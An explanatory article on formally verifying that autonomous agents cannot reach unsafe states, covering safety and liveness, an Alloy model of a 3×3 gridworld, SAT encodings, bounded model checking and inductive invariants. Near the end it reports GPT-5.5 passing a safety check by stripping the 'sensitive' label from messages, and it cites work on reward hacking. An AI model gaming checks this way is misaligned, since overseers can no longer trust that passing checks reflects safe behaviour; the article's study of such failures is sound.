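# Formal verification of safety properties for autonomous agents in changing environments

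## What does it mean for an environment to be safe for an agent?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a software tool, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. It also applies to autonomous agents, which are systems that choose their own actions, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. For an agent, the requirement is often that some kind of harm never happens. Whether that holds depends as much on the agent's surroundings as on the agent, so a robot that is harmless in one building may be dangerous in another.

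*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verification tool takes a description of the system, a description of its environment, and the property to check, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, an execution that shows how the violation occurs. All three inputs must be written in a logic that the tool can analyse, and such a description of agent and environment is a formal model. Alloy, for instance, is both a language for writing formal models and a tool for searching them.

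### States, configurations and traces

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) characterises an agent as something that persists over time, acts without waiting for a request, pursues goals, and works in an environment that nobody has fully specified. Verification can start from a simpler definition, in which the agent is whatever picks the actions and the environment is everything else that affects the outcome.

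For example, a delivery robot might work in a very small warehouse with four places: a charging dock, an aisle, a packing bench and a stairwell. The robot starts at the dock, and the aisle connects to each of the other places. A door separates the aisle from the stairwell, where the robot would fall down the stairs if it drove in.

A configuration is one complete choice of the environment's fixed features. Here the only fixed feature is the door, which the manager either locks or leaves open for the whole shift, so there are two configurations. A state describes everything that can change within a configuration while the agent is working. Here that is just the robot's position, but a fuller description would add its battery charge, its cargo and the forklift's location. If staff can open and shut the door during the shift, the door is part of the state instead.

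A transition system consists of a set of states, the states in which a run may begin, and the allowed steps from one state to another. From the aisle, the robot may go to the dock or the bench, and the transition system includes both steps without predicting which one the robot will take. A trace is a sequence of states linked by allowed steps, such as dock, aisle, bench, aisle, dock. A state is reachable if some trace from a starting state arrives at it. The dock, the aisle and the bench are the only reachable states when the door is locked, but all four states are reachable when it is open.

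An unsafe state is one that the specification forbids, in this case the robot in the stairwell. *Verse* (2026), a work on verifying scenarios with several agents, defines safety by comparing two sets. If $Reach$ is the set of reachable states and $U$ the set of unsafe ones, the system is safe exactly when

$$Reach \cap U = \emptyset,$$

that is, when the two sets have no state in common. A safe configuration is therefore one in which no trace leads to an unsafe state. The locked warehouse is safe. The open one is not, and the trace dock, aisle, stairwell is a counterexample.

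### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never enters the stairwell." A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every parcel eventually reaches the bench." Lamport (1977) introduced the terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, where he needed different proof techniques for the two.

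A finite recording can refute a "never" property but not an "eventually" property. If a robot must never fall down the stairs, a recording that ends with its fall proves a violation, because nothing the robot does later can change that. If the robot must eventually deliver a parcel, a recording of it circling for six hours without doing so doesn't prove a violation, because it could still deliver the parcel later.

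Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this into a pair of definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property $P$ as a set of executions. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \geq 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

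where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. In words, every execution that violates $P$ does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. For liveness they require the opposite of every finite beginning $\alpha$:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. A tool can therefore refute the property only by producing an infinite run that violates it, such as a loop that the robot could repeat forever.

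Some safety properties sound like promises of something good. "The parcel arrives within ten minutes" is one, because a recording of ten minutes without a delivery is enough to show that it was violated. Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety in this technical sense is not enough to make an agent useful, since a robot that stays switched off at its dock never enters the stairwell but delivers nothing.

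### What the verdict depends on

Whether the warehouse is safe depends on what the agent may do, what the environment may do, and what counts as unsafe. Changing any of these can reverse the answer.

Whether an environment is safe for a robot depends on what the robot can do, how the environment can change, and what the safety requirement forbids. If the stairwell door is shut but not latched, a robot that cannot push doors will never get through, but the same robot fitted with an arm could. The robot could also reach the stairwell without an arm if staff may prop the door open during the shift. Even with the door locked, a new rule can make the environment unsafe. If the fire officer forbids the robot to stand in the aisle because it blocks the exit, and every trip to the bench crosses the aisle, then a configuration that was safe yesterday is unsafe today, although neither the robot nor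 the building has changed.

Each of these changes adds an action for the agent, a step for the environment, or a state to the forbidden list. Such additions can make a safe configuration unsafe but never the reverse, because they add traces or places where a trace can end badly. Engineers use this fact when they do not know exactly how an environment behaves. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes the classical approach, in which the formal models of both system and environment are usually nondeterministic. These models allow several next steps without fixing which one occurs, so that they cover every possible behaviour. If the manager does not know when staff open the door, the formal model can let them open it at any time, and a verdict of safe then holds whenever they actually open it.

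The drawback is false alarms, since a counterexample may rely on behaviour that never occurs in practice. Seshia and colleagues think this drawback can be prohibitive for systems that use machine learning. They give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables, and a formal model broad enough to cover everything would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

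### Safe for one policy, or safe whatever the agent does

"What the agent may do" can mean what it may do under one particular policy or under any policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which Foster writes as a function $\pi : H \to A$ from the history of observations and actions so far to the next action. If the stairwell door is open but the robot's policy is to shuttle between dock and bench, the robot never enters the stairwell. The warehouse is therefore safe for that policy, but not for every policy, because another would take the robot through the door.

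An environment that is safe under any behaviour is also safe under each particular policy, so a proof of this stronger property still holds when the policy changes. If an engineer replaces the navigation software, the proof that relies on the locked door remains valid, but the proof about the shuttle policy no longer applies. Fewer environments have the stronger property, because an agent can often do damage with the same actions it uses for useful work. In those cases, the environment can be safe only under particular policies.

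Probabilities make the distinction more precise. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of reaching a set of target states within $k$ steps under a fixed policy, and the maximum and minimum of that probability over all policies. Suppose the target states are the unsafe ones. If the maximum is zero, the environment is safe whatever the agent does. If the maximum is positive but the minimum is zero, safety depends on the policy. If the minimum is positive, no policy is safe, as when a floor is so slippery that any robot, moving or standing, sometimes slides through the open door.

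When an agent plans as it acts, it is hard to say which policy to verify. Foster proposes a safety envelope, a set of acceptable states that must contain every state reachable under any policy the agent might generate. Foster doubts that anyone can prove this directly for an open-ended agent, except perhaps vacuously. One can instead ignore how the agent plans and assume it could take any available action at each step. This check is cruder, since it may fail because of a path the agent would never take, but it doesn't require understanding the agent. To make such checks succeed by design, Foster recommends putting the constraint in a small mechanism outside the agent, such as a sandbox or a permission system, and verifying that mechanism, which in the warehouse is the lock.

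### From one run to every environment

Testing the robot means observing one run in one configuration. A verification tool can cover all runs in one configuration, or all runs in all configurations. A robot with four moves available at each step has $4^{10}$ possible sequences of ten moves, a little over a million. A building with twenty doors, each locked or open, has $2^{20}$ configurations, which is the same number. Together they make about a trillion ten-move runs, and adding a moving object such as a forklift would increase the total.

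In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. His university's computer multiplied numbers of 27 bits each, which gives $2^{54}$ possible multiplications. At $2^{14}$ a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from reasoning about a mechanism's internal structure. Interaction makes exhaustive testing even harder. Lamport observed that when several processes run at their own pace, there are too many possible orders of events to test them all, and the same is true for a robot sharing a floor with people and forklifts.

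The slogan needs a qualification, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* credits to Dijkstra himself. If there are finitely many inputs and someone tries them all, the tests amount to a proof. The four-place warehouse has only two configurations, so a person could check them by hand. Verification tools are useful when listing every possibility is impractical but the structure of the problem lets a program rule out many at once.

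Many of these tools use a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Given "(a or b) and (not a or b)", it could answer that b is true and a is either true or false. If "and not b" is added, it will report that no values work. A typical solver tentatively sets a variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new constraint that prevents it from repeating the mistake, then backs up and tries again. To check the warehouse, a tool creates variables such as "the robot is in the aisle at step 1" and "the door is open". It then builds a formula that is true exactly when the robot starts at the dock, every step is allowed, and the robot is in the stairwell at a chosen step, such as step 2. Values that satisfy the formula describe a counterexample, including the configuration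 in which it occurs. If there are none, no trace of that length reaches the stairwell in either configuration.

Solvers often cope with very large formulas from engineering, but no known method is fast on every formula. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, requires exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. These results do not make verification tools faster for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

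### When the environment differs from the one in training

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a well-known DeepMind paper by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), illustrates how a change of environment can make an agent fail. It presents a set of small test environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In one, lava world, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. It trains on a single layout, and in the test layout the "bridge" across the lava has moved by one cell, up or down at random. The designers withheld other layouts from training because an agent that had practised on many variants would not face anything new in the test.

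A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms of the day, each trained for a million time steps. Both learned to collect reward in training, but did poorly once the lava had moved. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account, reports that the agent runs straight into the lava. In the terms above, every layout of lava world is unsafe under arbitrary behaviour, because an agent can always walk into the lava. The experiment tested one learned policy at a time, and a policy's good behaviour in one layout was little evidence of how it would behave in a layout that differed by a single cell.

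Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of the same environments. On the lava task, the models' average scores ranged from about −55 to −7, against a maximum of roughly 40. These scores are limited evidence about changed environments because the models had no training phase on the original layout and their prompts did not explain the task. In one failure that Çağatan and Zhao traced, GPT-5-mini wrongly placed itself in line with the gap and moved up into the lava. In another episode, the same model went around the lava.

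Experiments like these sample a few runs in two or three layouts. They don't establish whether an agent can ever go wrong in a given configuration, which depends on every trace, or how many of the possible configurations are safe. Model counting addresses the second question by computing how many assignments satisfy a formula without listing them. The experiments also don't establish whether an existing safety proof still applies after a wall moves or the agent gains a new action, or how much of the proof must be redone.

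## How are an agent and its environment written down in Alloy?

An agent starts in the top left cell of a 3×3 grid, and a hazard lies in the bottom right cell. In (row, column) notation, these cells are (1,1) and (3,3). At each step the agent either stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right into a cell without a wall. The start and the hazard never have walls, but each of the other seven cells may, which gives $2^7 = 128$ layouts. A layout is safe if no sequence of moves takes the agent to the hazard.

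The grid without walls is unsafe, since the agent can go right twice and down twice. Walls at (1,2) and (2,1) make the layout safe because they confine the agent to its corner. Checking all 128 layouts by eye would be tedious and would probably lead to mistakes, but Alloy can check them from a description of about twenty lines.

Researchers in the Software Design Group at MIT created Alloy, and Daniel Jackson directs the project. According to the Alloy website, the language draws on Z (an earlier notation for specifying software), on Tarski's calculus of relations, and on linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. Its users write constraints instead of instructions. A file with no constraints permits every behaviour, and each constraint that the author adds removes some. This is the grid in Alloy 6:

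```alloy
abstract sig Cell { adj: set Cell }
one sig C11, C12, C13,
        C21, C22, C23,
        C31, C32, C33 extends Cell {}
sig Wall in Cell {}
one sig Agent { var pos: one Cell }

fact Grid {
  let e = C11->C12 + C12->C13 + C21->C22 + C22->C23
        + C31->C32 + C32->C33 + C11->C21 + C12->C22
        + C13->C23 + C21->C31 + C22->C32 + C23->C33 |
    adj = e + ~e
}
fact Layout { no Wall & (C11 + C33) }
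fact Start  { Agent.pos = C11 }

pred move { Agent.pos' in Agent.pos.adj - Wall }
pred stay { Agent.pos' = Agent.pos }
fact Moves { always (move or stay) }

pred unsafe { Agent.pos = C33 }
assert Safe { always not unsafe }

run {}
check Safe
```

### The code line by line

The first line declares a signature, which is Alloy's word for a set of objects. Inside it, `adj` is a relation, a collection of ordered pairs of cells, and `set` allows a cell any number of neighbours. The next declaration names the nine cells. For example, `C12` is the cell in row 1, column 2. `one` gives each name exactly one object, and `abstract` means there are no cells besides these nine.

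`Wall in Cell` declares a subset of the cells, so being a wall is a property that a cell has or lacks. The agent has one field, `pos`, which always holds exactly one cell. The keyword `var` lets its value change from step to step.

The `Grid` fact lists the twelve pairs of cells that share an edge. The arrow forms a pair, the plus sign combines the pairs into one relation `e`, and `~e` contains the same pairs reversed. So `adj` has 24 pairs, and the agent can cross each edge in both directions. In `Layout`, the ampersand gives the overlap of two sets and `no` requires it to be empty, which keeps walls out of the start and the hazard.

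`Start` requires the agent to be in (1,1) only in the first state of a trace, because this fact has no temporal operators. HASLab's *An overview of Alloy*, a tutorial by Alloy researchers, explains that such facts apply only to the first state. `Grid` and `Layout` have no temporal operators either, but they hold in every state because nothing they mention can change.

In `move`, the dot follows a relation, so `Agent.pos` is the agent's cell and `Agent.pos.adj` is the set of that cell's neighbours. Subtracting `Wall` leaves the neighbours the agent may enter. For instance, if the agent is at (1,1), the neighbours are (1,2) and (2,1), and if there is a wall at (1,2), only (2,1) remains. `pos'` is the value of `pos` at the next step, so the whole line means "the agent's next cell is an open neighbour of its current cell". In `stay`, the next cell is the same as the current one.

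`move` and `stay` are predicates. A predicate is a named formula that has no effect until another part of the file uses it, whereas a fact constrains every instance. The `Moves` fact uses both predicates to require the agent to move or stay at every step, but it doesn't specify which. The agent in this model has no policy for choosing between them, so a verdict of safe covers any choices it might make.

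`unsafe` describes the forbidden state, and `Safe` is the assertion that this state never occurs. Alloy tests an assertion rather than assuming it is true.

### Why the walls are fixed and the position is not

The `var` keyword separates states from configurations. According to *Behavioral modeling*, a chapter of the online textbook Practical Alloy, the immutable parts of a formal model usually make up a system's configuration. In the grid, the only immutable part that can differ between traces is the set of walls. Each choice of walls is a layout, and the agent's position is the state. The Analyzer's window has a "New Config" button for getting a trace with different walls and a "New Trace" button for getting a different route through the same walls. A user could see every layout by pressing "New Config" 127 times.

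Adding `var` to the declaration, so that it reads `var sig Wall in Cell {}`, would let the walls change over time. The `Layout` fact would then apply only to the first state, and nothing else would constrain the walls after that. Alloy lets an unconstrained mutable set take any value, so walls could appear and vanish at every step. An agent shut in its corner could wait for the walls to disappear and walk to the hazard, so no initial arrangement of walls would be safe. An author who wants movable walls has to specify how they move and add what Practical Alloy calls a frame condition, such as `Wall' = Wall`, to each action that leaves them unchanged.

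Before Alloy 6, users had to model time explicitly. Tinelli (2017) wrote a teaching example in which rovers drive around a grid. It declares a `Time` signature, attaches a time to every position and direction, and passes two times to every action. HASLab calls this style time-consuming and error-prone. Electrum, a research extension of Alloy, added `var` and the temporal operators, and both became standard in Alloy 6. Wayne writes in *Alloy 6* that Alloy's weak support for concurrency was a critical reason Amazon Web Services chose TLA+, a rival language, instead.

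### Running, checking and scope

The file ends with two commands. `run` searches for an instance that satisfies the facts and any constraints in the braces. Here the braces are empty, so any layout with any trace will do. `check` searches for an instance that satisfies the facts but violates the assertion. For the grid it finds one, perhaps the layout without walls and an agent that walks to (3,3) and stays there. This result is correct but unsurprising, since nobody expected all 128 layouts to be safe.

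A narrower claim is more useful to an engineer:

```alloy
check { C33.adj in Wall implies always not unsafe }
```

This tests whether walls in both cells next to the hazard are enough to protect it. In one check, Alloy finds no counterexample on any route through the 32 layouts that have those two walls.

Alloy searches only within a scope, which limits the number of objects. The default is three for each top-level signature, according to the Alloy documentation's *Commands* page, and adding `for 5` after a command raises it to five. The grid doesn't need this clause because its declarations already fix nine cells and one agent. A separate limit, the horizon, applies to the number of steps. Its default of ten is ample for a grid this small.

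### From relations to true-or-false variables

The Analyzer does not go through layouts one at a time. It translates the formal model into a formula for a SAT solver, using an engine called Kodkod. (Alloy 6 uses Pardinus, an extension of Kodkod that handles time.)

Kodkod starts from a finite list of objects, here the nine cells and the agent. Each relation gets a lower bound, the tuples it must contain, and an upper bound, the tuples it may contain. Practical Alloy's *Model finding* describes the result as a table of true-or-false entries, one for every conceivable tuple. An entry is true if its tuple is in the lower bound and false if it is outside the upper bound. Every other entry becomes a Boolean variable whose value the solver has to find.

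For the wall set, the lower bound is empty and the declaration `Wall in Cell` allows all nine cells. That makes nine variables, which one can write $w_{11}$ to $w_{33}$, where $w_{12}$ is true if (1,2) has a wall. The `Layout` fact forces $w_{11}$ and $w_{33}$ to be false. Seven variables remain free, each with two possible values, and their $2^7 = 128$ combinations are the layouts. Someone who used Kodkod directly could build the restriction into the bounds:

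$$\emptyset \subseteq Wall \subseteq \{C12, C13, C21, C22, C23, C31, C32\}.$$

If the engineer already knew of a wall at (2,2), moving `C22` into the lower bound would leave six free variables and 64 layouts.

The adjacency relation has $9 \times 9 = 81$ possible pairs, but the `Grid` fact settles them all, 24 as true and 57 as false. The position is different because it can change, so it needs new variables at every step. Let $p_{c,t}$ mean that the agent is in cell $c$ at step $t$. Ten steps require 90 such variables, whereas the walls need only one set for the whole trace. Exactly one $p_{c,t}$ is true at each step, and the rule for moving and staying becomes

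$$p_{c,t+1} \rightarrow p_{c,t} \lor \Big(\neg w_c \land \bigvee_{d \in N(c)} p_{d,t}\Big),$$

where $N(c)$ is the set of neighbours of $c$. In words, an agent that is in a cell now was either there a step ago, or was next to it and the cell has no wall.

To check a property, Alloy combines the facts with the property's negation, and the property is valid if the resulting formula has no solution (Cunha, 2019, *Relational Model Finding*, lecture slides). For `Safe`, the negation is that $p_{33,t}$ is true at some step. As in the warehouse, a solution includes the configuration, given here by the values of the $w$ variables.

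Jackson's *Boolean Compilation of Relational Specifications* (1998) reported that a naive translation into the form SAT solvers need ran out of memory on realistic specifications. Torlak and Jackson's *Kodkod* later introduced a sparse representation of the tables, a more compact form for the Boolean formulas, and a better way to detect symmetry, which arises when objects are interchangeable. If a formal model has three unnamed robots, for example, an instance in which the first one crashes is equivalent to one in which the second does, so the solver can skip the duplicates. Kodkod does not treat the grid's cells as interchangeable, because each has its own name. It therefore counts a layout with one wall at (1,2) separately from its mirror image with one wall at (2,1), and the total remains 128.

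### The small scope hypothesis

The grid has only nine cells and one agent, so the scope covers all of it. Most formal models describe systems of no fixed size, such as a warehouse with any number of robots. A check in a scope of five then covers every case with up to five robots but none with more. Alloy's users rely on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors have a small counterexample. Jackson presented it in 1998 as an observation that errors in specifications can usually be demonstrated with small counterexamples, "so a small scope often suffices."

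The evidence comes mainly from looking back at bugs people found. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, for example, analysed five web security mechanisms in Alloy, and every flaw showed up within a scope of eight and two minutes of computing. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) provides a more systematic test, although that was not its main purpose. It used thousands of wrong answers from students who tried to express 43 requirements in Alloy. A brute-force search showed that for most requirements a handful of examples could expose every wrong answer. In most cases, two valid and two invalid examples were enough, with at most three objects of each kind.

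Both results are encouraging, but student exercises are small, and a tally of known bugs is biased towards bugs that are easy to find. The tools that produced this evidence would miss an error that needs twenty objects to appear. Exceptions are also easy to construct. If a robot's memory overflows on its sixth task, checks with five tasks will not find the error. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for bugs with Alloy, but it is only weak evidence that a system of unlimited size has none.

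### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

A check also passes when the facts rule out every possible counterexample. In the extreme case, the facts contradict each other. If an author adds `all c: Cell | #c.adj = 4`, forgetting that cells at the edge of the grid have fewer than four neighbours, no instance satisfies the facts. Every `check` then passes, even one asserting that the agent starts at the hazard. HASLab therefore recommends beginning with an empty `run`, which will report that there are no instances.

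An over-strong fact can be harder to notice. Suppose the building code requires a wall in at least one of the two cells next to the hazard. The right formula is `some C33.adj & Wall`, which permits 96 of the 128 layouts, many of them unsafe. A hurried author writes this instead:

```alloy
fact BuildingCode { C33.adj in Wall }
```

This requires both walls and leaves 32 layouts, all of them safe. `check Safe` now passes, and the author may conclude that the building code protects the agent. An empty `run` raises no alarm, because 32 layouts still satisfy the facts. To expose the mistake, the author has to ask for something that ought to be possible:

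```alloy
run { one C33.adj & Wall } expect 1
```

The intended rule permits 64 layouts with exactly one of the two walls, but the faulty fact permits none. The clause `expect 1` records that an instance should exist, so the Analyzer flags the discrepancy. Cunha and Macedo recommend writing valid examples to catch rules that are too strict and invalid examples to catch rules that are too loose.

The same formula was harmless in the earlier check because it stood before `implies`, which made the result explicitly about layouts with both walls. As a fact, it restricts every result in the file to those layouts, and anyone who reads only the assertion will miss the restriction.

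Facts about movement can also hide unsafe traces. An author might reason that an agent in the hazard is destroyed and cannot move, and so add `Agent.pos != C33` to the `move` predicate. If the author also deletes `stay`, `check Safe` passes in every layout, even the one without walls, because Alloy considers only infinite traces. An agent that enters the hazard has no next step, so Alloy discards its trace and keeps only those in which the agent never enters the hazard. Running `run { eventually unsafe }` reveals the error because it finds no trace. Practical Alloy advises always allowing a step in which nothing changes, partly to avoid such dead ends.

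In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) found a related problem in Flipper, a Python library for switching features on and off. Its documentation says that every feature flag has a unique name, but the code never checks for duplicates. They asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to write one Alloy specification from the documentation and another from the code, and then to write software tests from each. The specification from the documentation expressed uniqueness as a predicate, and the tests derived from it exposed the bug in all three runs. The specification from the code expressed uniqueness as a fact, and no test looked for duplicates. As in the grid, properties written as facts go untested, though Rashid and Malik examined only two libraries and found the bug in one.

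### What other languages express more easily

Alloy is convenient when the hard part is the structure of the environment, such as which cells have walls or who has access to which file. It is weak at arithmetic, because it encodes numbers as bits and covers only a small range. TLA+, which Lamport designed for concurrent and distributed systems, handles numbers and sequences more naturally. Wayne notes that TLA+ raises an error if an action leaves part of the next state unspecified, whereas Alloy silently allows any value.

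SMV is the input language of a family of tools that can check finite systems without a limit on the number of steps. Alloy can pass a formal model to one of these tools, NuSMV, when the user asks for unlimited steps. UPPAAL adds clocks that measure real time, so it suits a requirement such as "the robot leaves the crossing within five seconds of the alarm." PRISM adds probabilities. If one move in ten on the grid slipped sideways, PRISM could calculate the chance of ending up in the hazard, while Alloy could only report whether it was possible.

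### Can language models write the Alloy?

Few programmers know Alloy, so it would help if a language model could translate a plain description into it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, tested how well OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 do this for eleven standard properties, such as that a relation is transitive or that a graph has no cycles. They compared the models' formulas with reference formulas and found that language models can write correct Alloy from English descriptions of such properties. These are textbook properties that fit on a line or two, and none describes an agent that moves.

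Whole formal models were much harder for the language models of 2025 to write. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for describing real software formally, included a small Alloy trial. It gave four language models three attempts each at modeling a spinlock, a simple mechanism that stops two processes from using the same data at once. Only GPT-5 produced Alloy without syntax errors, but its formal model scored zero when the Analyzer ran it.

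Part of the trouble was unfamiliar notation. Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 for 258 Alloy test cases of the kind that guards against over-strong and over-weak facts. With no Alloy code in the prompt, 46% of its answers were valid. One worked example raised this to 79%, and a graded series of five raised it to 96%. With five valid and five invalid examples for each requirement, the tests missed on average only about 6% of the students' wrong specifications. Some of GPT-5's errors came from misinterpreting the requirements. It repeatedly took "a professor cannot teach colleagues" to refer to all other professors, when it meant those who teach the same course, a mistake many students had also made.

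By 2026 syntax was no longer the main obstacle for language models, at least in TLA+, the language used in the best recent comparison. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports results for eleven models on eleven real systems. Their syntax was close to perfect, but on average only about 46% of their work passed the check against the real system's recorded steps. Models tended to reproduce the textbook version of a protocol. In one case Claude Sonnet described a voting procedure that kept a server's old vote alongside its new one, although the actual software overwrites the old vote. Specula, an agent built for the task by the team that wrote the article, got full scores on the same benchmark.

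In *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, a developer of distributed systems describes teams whose agents already write all of the specifications, including those in Alloy. The developer saw no measurable improvement in the code that agents generated from these specifications, but Alloy did expose defects in the specifications. The report gives no figures, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

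A specification can also be consistent, pass its check and still allow unwanted behavior. In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, Cunha (2026) built Foundry, a tool in which GPT-5.5 proposes rules for an application. Foundry translates the rules into Alloy 6, checks them, and returns any counterexample to GPT-5.5 for another try. In one example, the application stores messages that it failed to process, and the safety property is that no stored message carries the label "sensitive". GPT-5.5's first proposal passed the check by removing the label from sensitive messages. After Cunha added two short scenarios, one that the design had to allow and one that it had to forbid, GPT-5.5 produced the intended rules on the first attempt.

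## Can the agent reach an unsafe state?

Once a formal model correctly describes the agent and its environment, a tool can look for a sequence of steps that leads to an unsafe state. It can compute every state the agent can reach, search for a violation within a limited number of steps, or prove that the agent never leaves a set of safe states. The grid is small enough to try all three by hand.

### Computing the reachable set

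The most direct method begins with the starting states and keeps adding states that are one step away. Let $R_0$ be the set of starting states, and let $Post(R)$ be the set of states that the agent can enter in one step from a state in $R$. Then

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cup Post(R_i),$$

so $R_i$ contains every state that the agent can reach in at most $i$ steps. When a round adds nothing, later rounds cannot add anything either, and the set is complete. If there are finitely many states, this always happens eventually, because every earlier round adds at least one.

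Suppose the only wall in the grid is at (2,2). The rounds go as follows:

| Moves | Cells the agent can now reach for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) |
| 1 | (1,2), (2,1) |
| 2 | (1,3), (3,1) |
| 3 | (2,3), (3,2) |
| 4 | (3,3) |

The agent can reach the hazard in four moves, so the layout is unsafe. If the program records which cell led to each new one, it can trace a path back from the hazard and produce a counterexample, such as (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3). No counterexample is shorter, because a shorter path would have reached the hazard in an earlier round.

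With walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), the first round adds (1,2) and (2,1), and the second adds nothing. The layout is safe, even though both cells next to the hazard are open.

Burns and Tang (2022) explore their grids this way in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, using a to-do list. Their program takes the first state off the list, tries every allowed move, adds any new states to the end, and stops when the list is empty. The work is roughly proportional to the number of states and steps, which is manageable for nine cells. But a room with $n$ cells and $k$ identical agents has $\binom{n}{k}$ states, so fifty agents in a 10 by 10 room have about $10^{29}$. At a billion states a second, listing them would take about three trillion years. Some tools avoid the list by storing a set of states as a formula, which can be short even when the set is huge.

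### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking uses a SAT solver to search for a violation within a fixed horizon. Let $I$ be the start condition, $T$ the step relation, $U$ the condition for an unsafe state, and $w$ the configuration. For a horizon of $k$ steps, the formula is

$$I(s_0) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(w, s_i, s_{i+1}) \;\land\; \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} U(s_i).$$

In words, the trace begins in a starting state, each of its $k$ steps is allowed, and at least one of its states is unsafe. The step relation appears $k$ times, always with the same $w$. If there is no solution, no configuration has a violation within $k$ steps.

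On the grid, $I$ puts the agent in (1,1), $T$ is the rule for moving and staying, and $U$ puts the agent in (3,3). With a horizon of four moves, the formula has seven free wall variables and 45 position variables, one for each of the nine cells in each of the five states. If the only wall is in (2,2), the formula has exactly two solutions. One is the trace above, and the other is its mirror image, which passes through (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2).

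The engineer can also leave the wall positions unspecified and let the solver choose them. With a horizon of three moves, there is no solution in any of the 128 layouts, because each move raises the sum of the agent's row and column by at most one, and this sum has to rise from 2 to 6. With four moves, the formula has a solution for each of the 51 unsafe layouts (the next section explains how to count them). Every longer route to the hazard has a shortcut. For instance, an agent that goes from (2,3) to the hazard through (2,2) and (3,2) could step there directly instead.

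Alloy counts steps slightly differently. Its traces are infinite, and according to the Alloy website, the Analyzer represents each one as a lasso, a finite sequence whose last state loops back to itself or to an earlier state. The looping step counts towards the horizon, so the four-move counterexample needs five steps in Alloy, four to reach the hazard and one to stay there. As a result, `check Safe for 4 steps` passes and `check Safe for 5 steps` fails.

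### When a bounded check is complete

A bounded check that finds no violation proves safety only if its horizon is long enough to reveal any violation that exists. On the grid, a user who checked only three moves ahead would wrongly accept 51 layouts as safe.

In a system with $N$ states, a horizon of $N-1$ moves is always enough to find any reachable state. A shortest trace to a state never visits any state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The grid has nine cells, so eight moves are enough. Alloy's default of ten steps allows nine moves before the looping step, so its default check is complete for the grid.

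A smaller horizon often suffices, because it only needs to equal the greatest distance from the start to any state the agent can reach. On the grid this distance is six moves, when walls at (2,1) and (2,2) force an agent bound for (3,1) to go through (1,3) and (3,3). A horizon of four moves is enough to check only whether the agent can reach the hazard.

For larger systems, the bound from counting states is usually useless. A robot that can open and shut twenty doors has over a million states, and a formula with a million copies of the step relation is far too large to be practical. The greatest distance from the start to any reachable state may be much smaller, but finding it can be as hard as computing the reachable set. A solver can test a proposed horizon $k$ by looking for a trace of $k+1$ steps in which no state repeats, and $k$ is enough if no such trace exists. The horizon found this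 way can be much longer than necessary. On the empty grid it is eight moves, because the agent can visit all nine cells without repeating one, although every cell is within four moves of the start. Engineers therefore often raise the horizon until they run out of time, which shows only that no violation occurs within the number of steps they checked.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant proves safety for traces of every length without following any of them. It is a condition $Inv$ on states that satisfies three requirements:

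$$I(s) \rightarrow Inv(s)$$

$$Inv(s) \land T(w, s, s') \rightarrow Inv(s')$$

$$Inv(s) \rightarrow \neg U(s)$$

Suppose a condition holds at the start, every allowed step preserves it, and it excludes the unsafe states. By induction, it holds in every reachable state, so the agent can't reach an unsafe one. Each of these three requirements can be written as a formula that involves at most one step, so a solver can check them quickly even if the agent will run for years.

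In the layout with walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), a suitable invariant is "the agent is in (1,1), (1,2) or (2,1)". The agent starts in (1,1), and the invariant excludes (3,3). From (1,1) the agent can only stay or move to (1,2) or (2,1). From either of those cells it can only stay or return to (1,1), because walls and the grid's edge block every other direction.

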